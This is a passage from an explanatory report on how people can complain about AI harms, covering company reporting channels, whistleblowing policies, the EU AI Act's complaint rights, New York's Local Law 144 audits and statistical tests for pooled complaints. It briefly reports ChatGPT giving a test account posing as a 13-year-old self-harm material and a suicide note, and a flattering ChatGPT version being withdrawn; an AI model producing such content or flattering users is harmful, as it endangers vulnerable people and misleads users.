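The legal promise matters because testing can break a company's terms of use, as happened with the laboratory that OpenAI banned. The third change would suit the ranking tool, because a model that misreads a diploma for one hospital probably misreads it for all of them. Anthropic says it keeps informal channels open to researchers, which is better for them than a ban but gives them little to rely on in a dispute.

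A flaw report can succeed without helping anyone the flaw has already harmed. For example, the developer could thank the researcher and fix the tool without contacting the nurses.

Staff may know about a fault before outsiders do. OpenAI publishes a policy for staff that covers misconduct and AI safety concerns, forbids retaliation and has a section on reporting outside the company. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. The group had given OpenAI's leadership feedback on the previous version, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice.

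Anthropic has an emergency alert system for staff, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. It published its policy on reporting such breaches in December 2025. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed the publication as part of what it wanted to see. A misread nursing diploma would be unlikely to count as a breach of those rules, so an employee worried about it would have to use the general forum. Google's Code of Conduct sets out channels for its staff, but Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

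Internal channels matter because people tend to try them first. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards to people who report financial misconduct. Three-quarters of the recipients had first raised the problem inside their organisation. This figure covers only people who went on to report to the SEC, so it doesn't measure how often an internal report is enough. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing policy.

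### Tests and published figures

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's EU reporting form in September 2025. Its researchers opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and collected answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, including a fictional suicide note. They submitted a separate report for each of the 20 worst answers. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI sent only one reply within two weeks. It came after seven days, did not identify which report it was about and offered no next step.

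One account sent all 20 reports on one day, and they were similar, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single case. The researchers had also sometimes told ChatGPT that the material was for a presentation. That affects how shocking the answers are, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI for not replying. The test would be easy to repeat now that OpenAI has published a target for the UK.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the spreadsheets in which the company reports its EU complaint figures. OpenAI closes a report without further action if the content breaks neither the law nor the company's terms. This means a person can be harmed by an answer that breaks neither, and OpenAI will take no further action on their report.

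The response times can also mislead, because OpenAI calculates the figure for a broad category of content as the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory has. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports and a median of 100 hours, and two others had two reports each and a median of one hour, the published median would be one hour, even though about half of all the reports took 100 hours or more.

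OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists a more prominent figure, 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but these are reports that OpenAI sent to a US child-protection organisation, not complaints it received.

Social media has the most data on appeals. Maynard's blog post *DSA appeals do they work* adds up the figures that large platforms had to publish in the EU for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed their decision in about 17.7 million (39.1%) of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. Google Search had another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes, so the true rate across all complaints could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

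Even the lowest of these figures means that millions of people got a decision changed by asking. People are more likely to contest bad decisions, so the figures don't show that platforms get a third of all their decisions wrong. Restoring a post is much easier than giving a nurse a job that another nurse has already started.

There is less evidence on what makes an appeal feel fair. *AppealMod* (2023) discusses an experiment in which the type of appeal process did not affect how fair people thought it was. But the cases were hypothetical and the written appeals could not change the result, so participants had little reason to prefer one process to another. Many asked for a human to review the decision. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) looks at people who report other users' content, and treats consistent decisions, openness about the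 process and a chance to be heard as the main parts of fairness. Someone who reports a ChatGPT answer is in much the same position. A reply that doesn't identify the report is not open about the process and gives that person little sense that anyone listened.

Other industries have run grievance channels for longer, with poor results. *The Wild West of Company-Level Grievance Mechanisms* (Laplante, 2023) reports on a project that examined the websites of 559 companies. About 91% had a channel that could take human rights complaints, but only 13% had one that was open to anyone and came with a published procedure. Just 1% were fully transparent about procedures and outcomes. The project did no fieldwork, so a channel may work better or worse than its web page suggests.

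Laplante also cites a 2020 benchmark of 229 global companies, which found that only four had taken steps to evaluate whether their channels worked. In 4% of 225 serious allegations of abuse, companies provided a remedy that satisfied the victims. A misread diploma should be easier to correct than these unusually grave cases, but companies can have a complaint channel and still rarely provide a remedy.

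### Why a quiet channel proves little

Receiving few complaints doesn't show that a company's tool works well, because many of the people it misjudges may never complain. Suppose a tool misjudges 1,000 applicants in a year. If 10% of them suspect it, 20% of those know about the complaint channel and 25% of those trust it enough to write, the company will get five complaints. If a clearer rejection email raises the first two figures to 50% and 80%, the company will get 100 complaints, even though the tool is no worse.

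Something like this may be happening in Europe, where people can take disputes with social media platforms to independent bodies. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe (2025), received nearly 10,000 disputes in roughly its first ten months, of which more than 3,300 were within its scope. Eligible disputes grew by more than 500% between December 2024 and August 2025. The centre says it did not receive more disputes because most people don't know such bodies exist and some platforms seem to prefer it that way (Tech Buzz Ireland, *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*). The centre wants more people to use it, but its explanation is plausible for a service so new.

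Fear also keeps people from complaining. The nurse may want to apply to the same hospital again and worry that a complaint will count against her. OHCHR warns that promising confidentiality may not be enough to protect people, and that retaliation can take forms the company doesn't recognise. OpenAI says that misusing its complaints process, for example by sending clearly unfounded reports, may lead to action against the sender. It needs some defence against spam, but this warning could deter a nervous person from complaining.

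Others stay away because the channel looks useless. Oxfam's *Navigating Grievance Mechanisms* (2026) attributes low use partly to companies that design channels to satisfy a rule and have little contact with the people who need them. Using a bad channel can leave people feeling worse than before because the process can make them feel powerless and disrespected, according to a commentary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Companies' ineffective grievance mechanisms can amplify consequences of human rights abuses*.

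To find out which explanation applies, the hospital can ask a random sample of rejected applicants whether they know how to complain and whether they would dare to. It can also send in test complaints, as CCDH did, and check the responses. Until it has done this, it should not count a lack of complaints as evidence that the tool is fair.

### Companies as judges of their own harm

Laplante objects to leaving serious harms to channels that the responsible company designs, runs and pays for. Human rights law requires governments to protect people from abuse and ensure that victims can get an effective remedy. Laplante argues that a government cannot hand this duty to a company without supervising how the company carries it out. In 2023, Laplante knew of no government that actively supervised companies in this way.

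The main example is Barrick Gold, a mining company. Many women said that security guards at its mine in Papua New Guinea had sexually assaulted them, and the company set up a remedy programme for them in 2012. By June 2015, 119 women had given up their right to sue in exchange for packages that the campaign group EarthRights International put at about $8,000 each. Fourteen others refused, hired lawyers through EarthRights and got a better settlement. Barrick then reportedly raised the earlier payments by about $10,900 each, so the women who had accepted its offer got a comparable amount only because others had refused.

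In 2013, the UN's human rights office found no international law against these waivers but recommended using them as little as possible. In firmer guidance in 2021, it told companies not to make anyone give up the right to seek a remedy elsewhere.

Supporters of company channels reply that they can settle a problem early, as the Guiding Principles intend, before it grows into a larger conflict. They can also be free and local, while a lawsuit may take years. Even in the United States, courts deal with only about 10% of grievances, according to a study that Laplante cites. Laplante accepts much of this and does not want to abolish company channels, since some victims have no other route. In 2021, the European Parliament similarly called such channels useful for emergency relief and quick compensation for small damages, but wanted public authorities to regulate them closely.

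The disagreement is mostly about which cases a company should decide. The hospital and the developer should check before the interviews whether the tool misread a diploma, because no court could act that fast and admitting the mistake costs them little. But they should not decide whether the tool has unlawfully discriminated against hundreds of nurses, because finding that it had could cost them millions. For the same reason, the hospital should let the nurse accept her interview without waiving her right to take her evidence to a regulator or a court.

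## Complaint channels run by public authorities

A regulator can demand records that the nurse will never see, and it has no money at stake in her complaint. But most regulators that take complaints about AI do so to enforce laws against companies. They may use her complaint to open an investigation without deciding whether she should have had an interview.

The EU opened its main complaint channels for AI in 2025 and 2026, too recently for anyone to know how well they work. New York City has taken complaints about hiring tools since July 2023, and state auditors have tested its system by phoning in their own complaints.

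### Four rights under the EU's AI Act

Article 85 of the EU AI Act allows any person or organisation to complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. Complainants don't have to be users or victims, so a nurses' union could complain about a tool its members have never seen. The authority can examine the developer's documentation, data sets and source code, call for corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

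The complainant gets much less, because Article 85 does not itself entitle the nurse to a decision or compensation. Under the amended text, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, complaints "shall be taken into account" in market surveillance. This approach comes from product safety law, where a complaint about a faulty toaster helps inspectors decide which toasters to test. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, someone who complains to a data protection authority can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. Article 85 leaves other legal routes open, so the nurse can still sue for discrimination.

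Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system played a part in a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them. *Section 4*, a guide to the Act's remedies, describes this as a part of the Act that individuals can invoke directly. The nurse would ask the hospital rather than an authority, and the hospital would have to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, for example that software ranked her 80th and the recruiter read only the top 25 résumés. The explanation may not reveal the misread diploma, but it would give her details to put in a complaint.

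Article 89 lets "downstream providers", companies that build an AI system on another company's general-purpose model, file complaints. The developer of the ranking tool could complain, for instance, that the model's maker had withheld technical information the Act entitles the developer to. The complaint must give the facts, the rules at issue and the reasons for suspecting a breach, according to the copy of the article in *EU AI Act*.

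Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has protected them from retaliation by their employers.

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package that delayed the high-risk rules, kept all four rights, but the delay makes two of them much less useful for now. A complaint under Article 85 has to allege a breach, and the duties for hiring tools do not start until 2 December 2027. Until then, the tool could misread every foreign diploma without breaching those duties. The nurse would have grounds for a complaint today if a chatbot had interviewed her without disclosing that it was an AI, because that transparency rule already applies. Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, but a hospital could argue that it owes no explanation until the high-risk rules take effect.

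### The AI Office's three tools

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the AI Act directly, now has three complaint tools, one for each kind of complainant. The tool for insiders dates from November 2025, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). The Commission announced all three together when enforcement began in August 2026.

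| | Complaint Tool | Downstream provider channel | Whistleblower Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any person or organisation | Companies that build on another company's general-purpose model | Staff, contractors, shareholders, managers and others with a professional connection to the company |
| What it covers | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Breaches of the rules for general-purpose models (Articles 53 to 55) | Those same AI systems, and general-purpose models |
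| What to supply | Name, contact details, the country and a detailed description | A signed form with a name, contact details, reasons and proof of being a downstream provider | A report, with documents if available |
| Anonymous? | No | No | Yes |

The Complaint Tool covers less than its name suggests because the AI Office supervises only some AI systems. It supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves some systems to national authorities, mainly where a specialised regulator already exists.

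The European Commission asks complainants for their names so that it can assess and handle complaints properly. Insiders can stay anonymous because they could lose their jobs, and a secure inbox lets the AI Office ask them questions without learning who they are. They also get firmer commitments than other complainants. Pingen reports that they receive confirmation within seven working days and learn within fourteen whether the AI Office can take the case. They should hear about any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. People who use the Complaint Tool get a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if their complaint falls outside its remit.

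The case for requiring names is only partly convincing. It would be hard to check the nurse's own application without knowing who she is. But she might also want to report that several foreign-trained colleagues had the same experience, and like an employee, she may fear retaliation. Investigators could follow up on that report through a secure inbox without knowing her name.

Companies also have reasons to hesitate. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, examined the downstream channel's privacy statement and found that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file. The accused company can read the file to defend itself, so a small developer would be complaining openly about a supplier it may not be able to replace. Before the channel existed, however, the developer could do little except bargain with the supplier.

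### Where the nurse's complaint goes

The right authority for the nurse's complaint depends on who built the ranking tool and whether she is complaining about the developer or the hospital.

| Who made the tool | Complaint about the developer | Complaint about the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A software company, using another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| The company that also made the model | AI Office | National authority |
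| A very large platform, such as LinkedIn, as part of its service | AI Office | National authority |

She probably doesn't know which company made the model, so it makes sense to start by complaining to the national authority about the hospital. If she sends her complaint to the AI Office by mistake, the office can forward it to the national authority only with her consent.

A complainant may have trouble finding the national authority. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to choose their authorities. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, counted national contact points for eight of the 27 countries on the Commission's list in March 2026. The list still had eight in April: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The last three were awaiting final national approval. The entries for France, Germany and Poland were blank, but those countries may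 still have had authorities, because the Commission adds entries as it works through the notifications.

Enforcement of AI Act rules began on 2 August. The European Commission noted in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would work only if countries properly designated and funded their authorities.

The eight contact points are also very different organisations. A nurse in Latvia would write to a consumer protection centre, one in Italy to the national cybersecurity agency and one in Ireland to a government minister. Some of them will pass complaints to an authority that knows more about employment, and a complaint can get lost at that extra step.

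Neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have published the number or outcomes of complaints made under the Act. National authorities must report to the Commission every year, so some figures may follow. For now, the best evidence on how a public channel for AI complaints performs comes from New York.

### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since 5 July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer or employment agency that uses an "automated employment decision tool" has three duties:

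1. It must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it.
2. It must publish a summary of the results.
3. It must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

The notice must also list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses and include instructions for requesting an alternative process. The employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example for a disabled candidate.

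The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 12% of Black applicants and 16% of White applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break others.

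For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it leaves out the rest of the distribution. Suppose 150 men and 150 women apply, and 75 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but the top 25 could all be men, and a recruiter who reads only those 25 résumés would interview no women.

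The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested for the kinds of discrimination that Derek Mobley and D.K. allege. It also does not compare applicants by where they trained, so misread diplomas would show up only if they lowered the scores of a whole ethnic group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

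The complaint channel has the same narrow focus. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and people can use its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page to report an employer for using a tool without an audit, without publishing the results or without giving notice. The page does not list an unfair score as something to report. If the nurse applied to a New York hospital that had met all three requirements, she would have nothing to report under this law, even if the tool had ranked her last.

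### How few employers posted audits

Soon after enforcement began, researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count by other researchers, who found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

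These numbers do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have sent notices by email or posted the audit where the students didn't find it. Many could have decided that the law did not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two hospitals could therefore use identical software and only one need an audit, because it gave the software's score more weight than any other factor.

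The researchers call this "null compliance". Someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, because only the employer knows how it uses the software. This uncertainty also discourages complaints, since the nurse would have to accuse the hospital of failing to audit a tool she can't prove it uses.

Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and the researchers calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published audit with poor results could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. This may be why nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. An employer with a worse ratio could stop using the tool, decide that the law did not cover it or keep the audit private, and outsiders could not tell which of these had happened.

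Publishing more audits might not help applicants much. Consumer Reports' *New Research* summarises the same project and concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

### The state audit of December 2025

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In those two years the agency received two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

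The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general information line, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that operators misrouted 75% of the calls and that these calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The city also failed to log most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, and its online instructions did not explain how to file one.

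*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that three of 12 test calls went to the right place. With so few calls, the true misrouting rate could be from about 43% to 95%. Even 43% would be bad for a system that depends on complaints.

The auditors also repeated one of DCWP's checks, which covered 32 companies, and found at least 17 potential violations where the agency had found one case of non-compliance. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) explains that these concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has ruled on the potential violations. All 32 companies were in the sample because they had published an audit, so the check covered only employers that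 had at least tried to comply and could not detect those that used a tool and published nothing.

DCWP had not used its own formal procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

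The agency told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. As with company channels, a low number of complaints is poor evidence that non-compliance isn't widespread, especially if most callers never reach the agency.

*Null Compliance* had blamed the law itself, arguing that it gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt report that the state auditors found instead that the agency was allowed to look for violations but rarely did. The auditors' reading seems more plausible, since the agency had reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints. If the auditors are right, the city can fix much of the problem without passing a new law.

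DCWP accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to publish clearer instructions, train staff, track complaints from start to finish and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found. These refusals weaken the reforms considerably, because better call routing will help applicants who already suspect a violation but will do nothing about employers that keep their tools secret.

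### New York after the audit

The agency has changed a good deal since then. Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. The mayor's budget raised the agency's authorised staff to a record 561, but it employed only 409 people in May. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies published in November, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

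There is less sign of change for the hiring law, Local Law 144. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), given to the City Council in May, includes a long list of actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a used-car dealer and others, but does not mention the law. In October, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, which could include this one.

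City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools affect employees. City Council member Julie Won has proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP. Hoodline reports that the office would run an online portal for complaints about AI in hiring, housing, credit and city services. The office could recommend penalties but not impose them. A single portal would solve the routing problem. It could also accept complaints about unfair scores, which the current form leaves out, but only if the score broke some law.

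### Complaint rules in China and at the US Federal Trade Commission

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to run their own complaint channels. Each company must set up a convenient portal, publish its procedure and response times, deal with complaints promptly and tell complainants the result. Users can also complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules.

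Formally, this gives complainants more than Article 85 does, because it entitles them to hear the outcome. But the company sets its own deadline and decides complaints against itself, and the measures do not require it to publish how many it upheld. The nurse might not benefit either, since a hospital's internal ranking tool is not a service to the public.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes reports from anyone through its website but does not resolve individual cases. It adds the reports to a database that other law enforcement agencies can search, and uses them to choose targets for investigation. Advocacy groups also send it long legal complaints. In 2019 the privacy group EPIC asked the FTC to investigate HireVue, whose video platform D.K. later used, for analysing applicants' faces in recorded interviews. The FTC never announced a case. In January 2021 HireVue said it had dropped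 the facial analysis because it added too little to justify the concern. The complaint may have contributed to that decision, but it did not help applicants the software had already scored.

The FTC can do much more when it decides to act. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the company agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

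The FTC can use a subpoena to force a company to hand over records that no complainant could obtain. It still has to show that a practice was deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The nurse could hardly have avoided a tool she didn't know about, but she would have to persuade the FTC to look into the tool, and she could not make the agency rule on her application.

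## Turning individual complaints into evidence about a system

A single complaint rarely gives a regulator much evidence about a system. Suppose one ranking tool misjudges 2% of all applicants, while another misjudges 6% of nurses who trained abroad and 2% of everyone else. A nurse who loses an interview because the tool misread her diploma gets the same rejection email in both cases. Even if the hospital admits the mistake, she doesn't learn whether it was an isolated error or part of a pattern, because that depends on how the tool judged other applicants.

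Lawsuits over discrimination by software therefore often start with one person and grow into group cases, as Derek Mobley's case against Workday did. Lawsuits take years, but complaints could reveal a pattern much sooner if someone collects them in a form that allows comparison.

### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting individual reports about one AI system and analysing them together. Jessica Dai was also lead author of two 2025 studies that tried out parts of the idea. The table applies the scheme to the ranking tool.

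| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The one system that all the reports are about | The ranking tool |
| Affected population | Everyone who may report | All applicants whose résumés the tool ranked |
| Administrator | Whoever collects and analyses the reports | The developer, the hospital, a regulator or a nurses' union |
| Reports | Accounts of specific experiences | A rejection within an hour, with the date, the applicant's age group and the country of training |
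| Pooled evaluation | A continuing analysis of all the reports | A comparison of each group's share of complaints with its share of applicants |
| Action | What the administrator does if a pattern appears | Testing pairs of résumés, or switching off the ranking |

Many complaint systems lack the last two parts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards complaints to banks and other companies, which have to respond to each one. By contrast, the US agencies that run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that people report unusually often. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that has all the parts.

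Who runs a reporting system affects what happens to the results. A developer can act on findings at once, but it can also withhold embarrassing ones. An outside group can publish its findings but can't make the developer act on them. In 2020 and 2021 the nonprofit Mozilla collected reports from YouTube users and found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of the videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. FairFare had more success. The pay data it pools from ride-share drivers helped them organise and influenced legislation.

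Social media can informally turn some individual complaints into evidence about a system, as when public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. This is less likely to happen with an error like a misread nursing diploma, which doesn't affect many users or make for entertaining posts as the flattery did.

### Comparing shares of complaints

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for such reports. It compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of the affected population:

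ratio = share of complaints / share of population

The administrator chooses a factor, β, and flags the group when the evidence is strong enough that the true ratio exceeds β.

A high ratio can mean that the system harms the group more often, that its members complain more readily, or both. The two effects multiply:

ratio = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average. If the ratio is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, the relative risk is at least β/b.

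Suppose people over 50 are 20% of applicants and file 40% of complaints, twice their share of applicants. If they are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average applicant to report a harm, their risk of harm is at least 2/1.25 = 1.6 times the average. If they are twice as likely to report a harm, the same figures are consistent with an average risk (2/2 = 1).

The table shows both cases for 10,000 applicants, of whom the tool misjudges 1,000.

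| | Over 50 | 50 and under |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Complaints | 40 | 60 |
| Misjudged, if over-50s report 1.25 times as readily as average | 320 (16%) | 680 (8.5%) |
| Misjudged, if over-50s report twice as readily as average | 200 (10%) | 800 (10%) |

The complaints are identical in both cases, so analyzing them alone cannot show which case is true. Reports per harm also include mistaken complaints. A newspaper story about age bias in hiring might prompt many older applicants to complain after a fair rejection, which would raise the ratio without any change in the tool.

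The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If people over 50 report only half as readily as the average, a ratio of 2 means their risk is four times the average. A group that rarely complains might suffer serious harm and never reach the factor.

### Checking after every complaint

An administrator will want to check for a pattern each time a complaint arrives, because waiting for a fixed number leaves more people at risk. But an ordinary statistical test is designed for a single check. If one check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten evenly spaced checks have about a 19% chance, and anyone who keeps checking indefinitely will eventually get one. A sequential test sets a stricter standard so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, α.

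The simple-count version adds up the complaints from a group and flags the group when the total reaches

tβm + ½√(2.07 t ln(k(2 + log₂ t)² / α))

where t is the number of complaints so far, m is the group's share of the population and k is the number of groups. The first term is the number of complaints the group would file if its ratio were exactly β. The second is a safety margin for chance, repeated checks and the number of groups.

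When the observed ratio is 2, the true ratio may be lower, so the administrator has to test a lower factor, such as 1.5. A flag would then support a relative risk of at least 1.5/1.25, or 1.2. The table shows the test for people over 50, with ten groups and α at 5%.

| Complaints so far | From people over 50 | Needed for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 53 |
| 300 | 120 | 130 |
| 600 | 240 | 237 |

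If the share stayed at exactly 40%, the flag would come after about 520 complaints.

The betting version is usually faster. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the next complaint will come from someone over 50. The odds would be fair if people over 50 filed 30% of complaints, which is 1.5 times their share of applicants. After each complaint, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(x − βm)

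where λ is the size of the bet, and x is 1 if the complaint comes from someone over 50 and 0 if it doesn't. With λ at 0.5, a complaint from someone over 50 multiplies the money by 1.35, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.85. If the true share is 30%, the gains and losses cancel out on average, and the chance of ever reaching $200 is at most 1 in 200. Ten gamblers, one for each group, have at most a 5% chance that any of them gets there by luck.

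If the true share is 40%, the gambler reaches $200 after about 235 complaints, less than half the number the count version needs. The published method starts with no bet and adjusts λ after every complaint, so it would probably take a little longer.

Adding groups requires relatively few extra complaints. With 100 groups instead of ten, the gambler needs $2,000, which takes about 340 complaints. Small groups require many more. If Deaf applicants are 1% of the total and file 2% of complaints, their ratio is also 2, but the flag takes roughly 6,900 complaints even with the best fixed bet. By comparison, New York City's enforcement agency received two complaints about hiring tools in two years.

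Someone also has to choose the groups in advance and ask about them on the form. The groups need not be demographic. For a vaccine, a group could be everyone who received a dose from one batch, and for the ranking tool, it could be everyone who trained in one country.

### The vaccine and mortgage results

Dai and colleagues first tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers already knew that young men had a higher risk. The team fed the VAERS reports into the test in the order they arrived, using 29 groups based on age and sex and setting α at 10%.

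With the betting method and a factor of 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. The count method needed 69 reports to flag the men and 530 to flag the boys. A quicker count method, whose guarantee is only approximate, flagged the men after 34 reports.

The factor of 2 does not mean that young men had twice the average risk. For this experiment the researchers used a second formula, which estimates a group's rate of harm directly:

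rate of harm ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

Here t is the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and f is the rate at which unharmed members report, each divided by the whole population's reporting rate. The team assumed that f is at most 2 for every group. If so, a ratio reliably above 2 shows only that some of the group's cases are real.

The formula is also sensitive to guesses. With β at 1.5, t at 2 and f at 1, the rate of harm is at least 50%. If f is actually 1.4, the minimum drops to about 17%.

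The result is still impressive because it came from only 61 reports and later studies confirmed the pattern. But the researchers chose the side effect with hindsight, so the experiment does not show that the test would have picked out myocarditis from all the other complaints. They point out that doctors had already raised the alarm through case reports in early 2021. They also had to estimate each group's share of vaccinated people by multiplying the share for its age by the share for its sex.

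The mortgage experiment, which was harder, used 2019 data on conventional loans from three of the largest US lenders, with 115 groups based on sex, race and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. There were no complaints to analyse, so Dai and colleagues simulated them under three assumptions about who complains. The table gives the betting method's average results over 100 random orderings, with α again at 10%. "True risk" is the relative risk of the first group flagged, calculated from the full data.

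| Who complains | Complaints needed, factor 1.2 | True risk | Complaints needed, factor 1.8 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with the weakest finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The method found groups with a clearly raised risk even when most complaints came from people the lender had good reason to refuse. Raising the factor from 1.2 to 1.8 made the method take more than ten times as long. One of the 100 runs in the top row had flagged no group after 40,000 complaints. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a low factor and raising it later, which does not invalidate the test.

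The count method needed between 1,065 and 2,002 complaints at a factor of 1.2. It was slower than the betting method in the paper's results, although one sentence in the paper describes it as faster. The approximate count method failed badly in one case, where the factor was 1.6 and complaints came mostly from people with the weakest finances. It flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 1.05. Some groups in that case reported up to 2.7 times as readily per harm as the average, so a factor of 1.6 was far too low to rule out a difference in reporting.

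A higher risk in this data would justify asking the lender for its records, but it does not prove discrimination either, since a lender can have other reasons to refuse someone with little debt.

### What doctors reported about AI scribes

The ratio test requires a harm and a list of groups chosen in advance. When nobody knows what to look for, an administrator can instead sort written complaints by topic. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with doctors' feedback on an Abridge program that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes.

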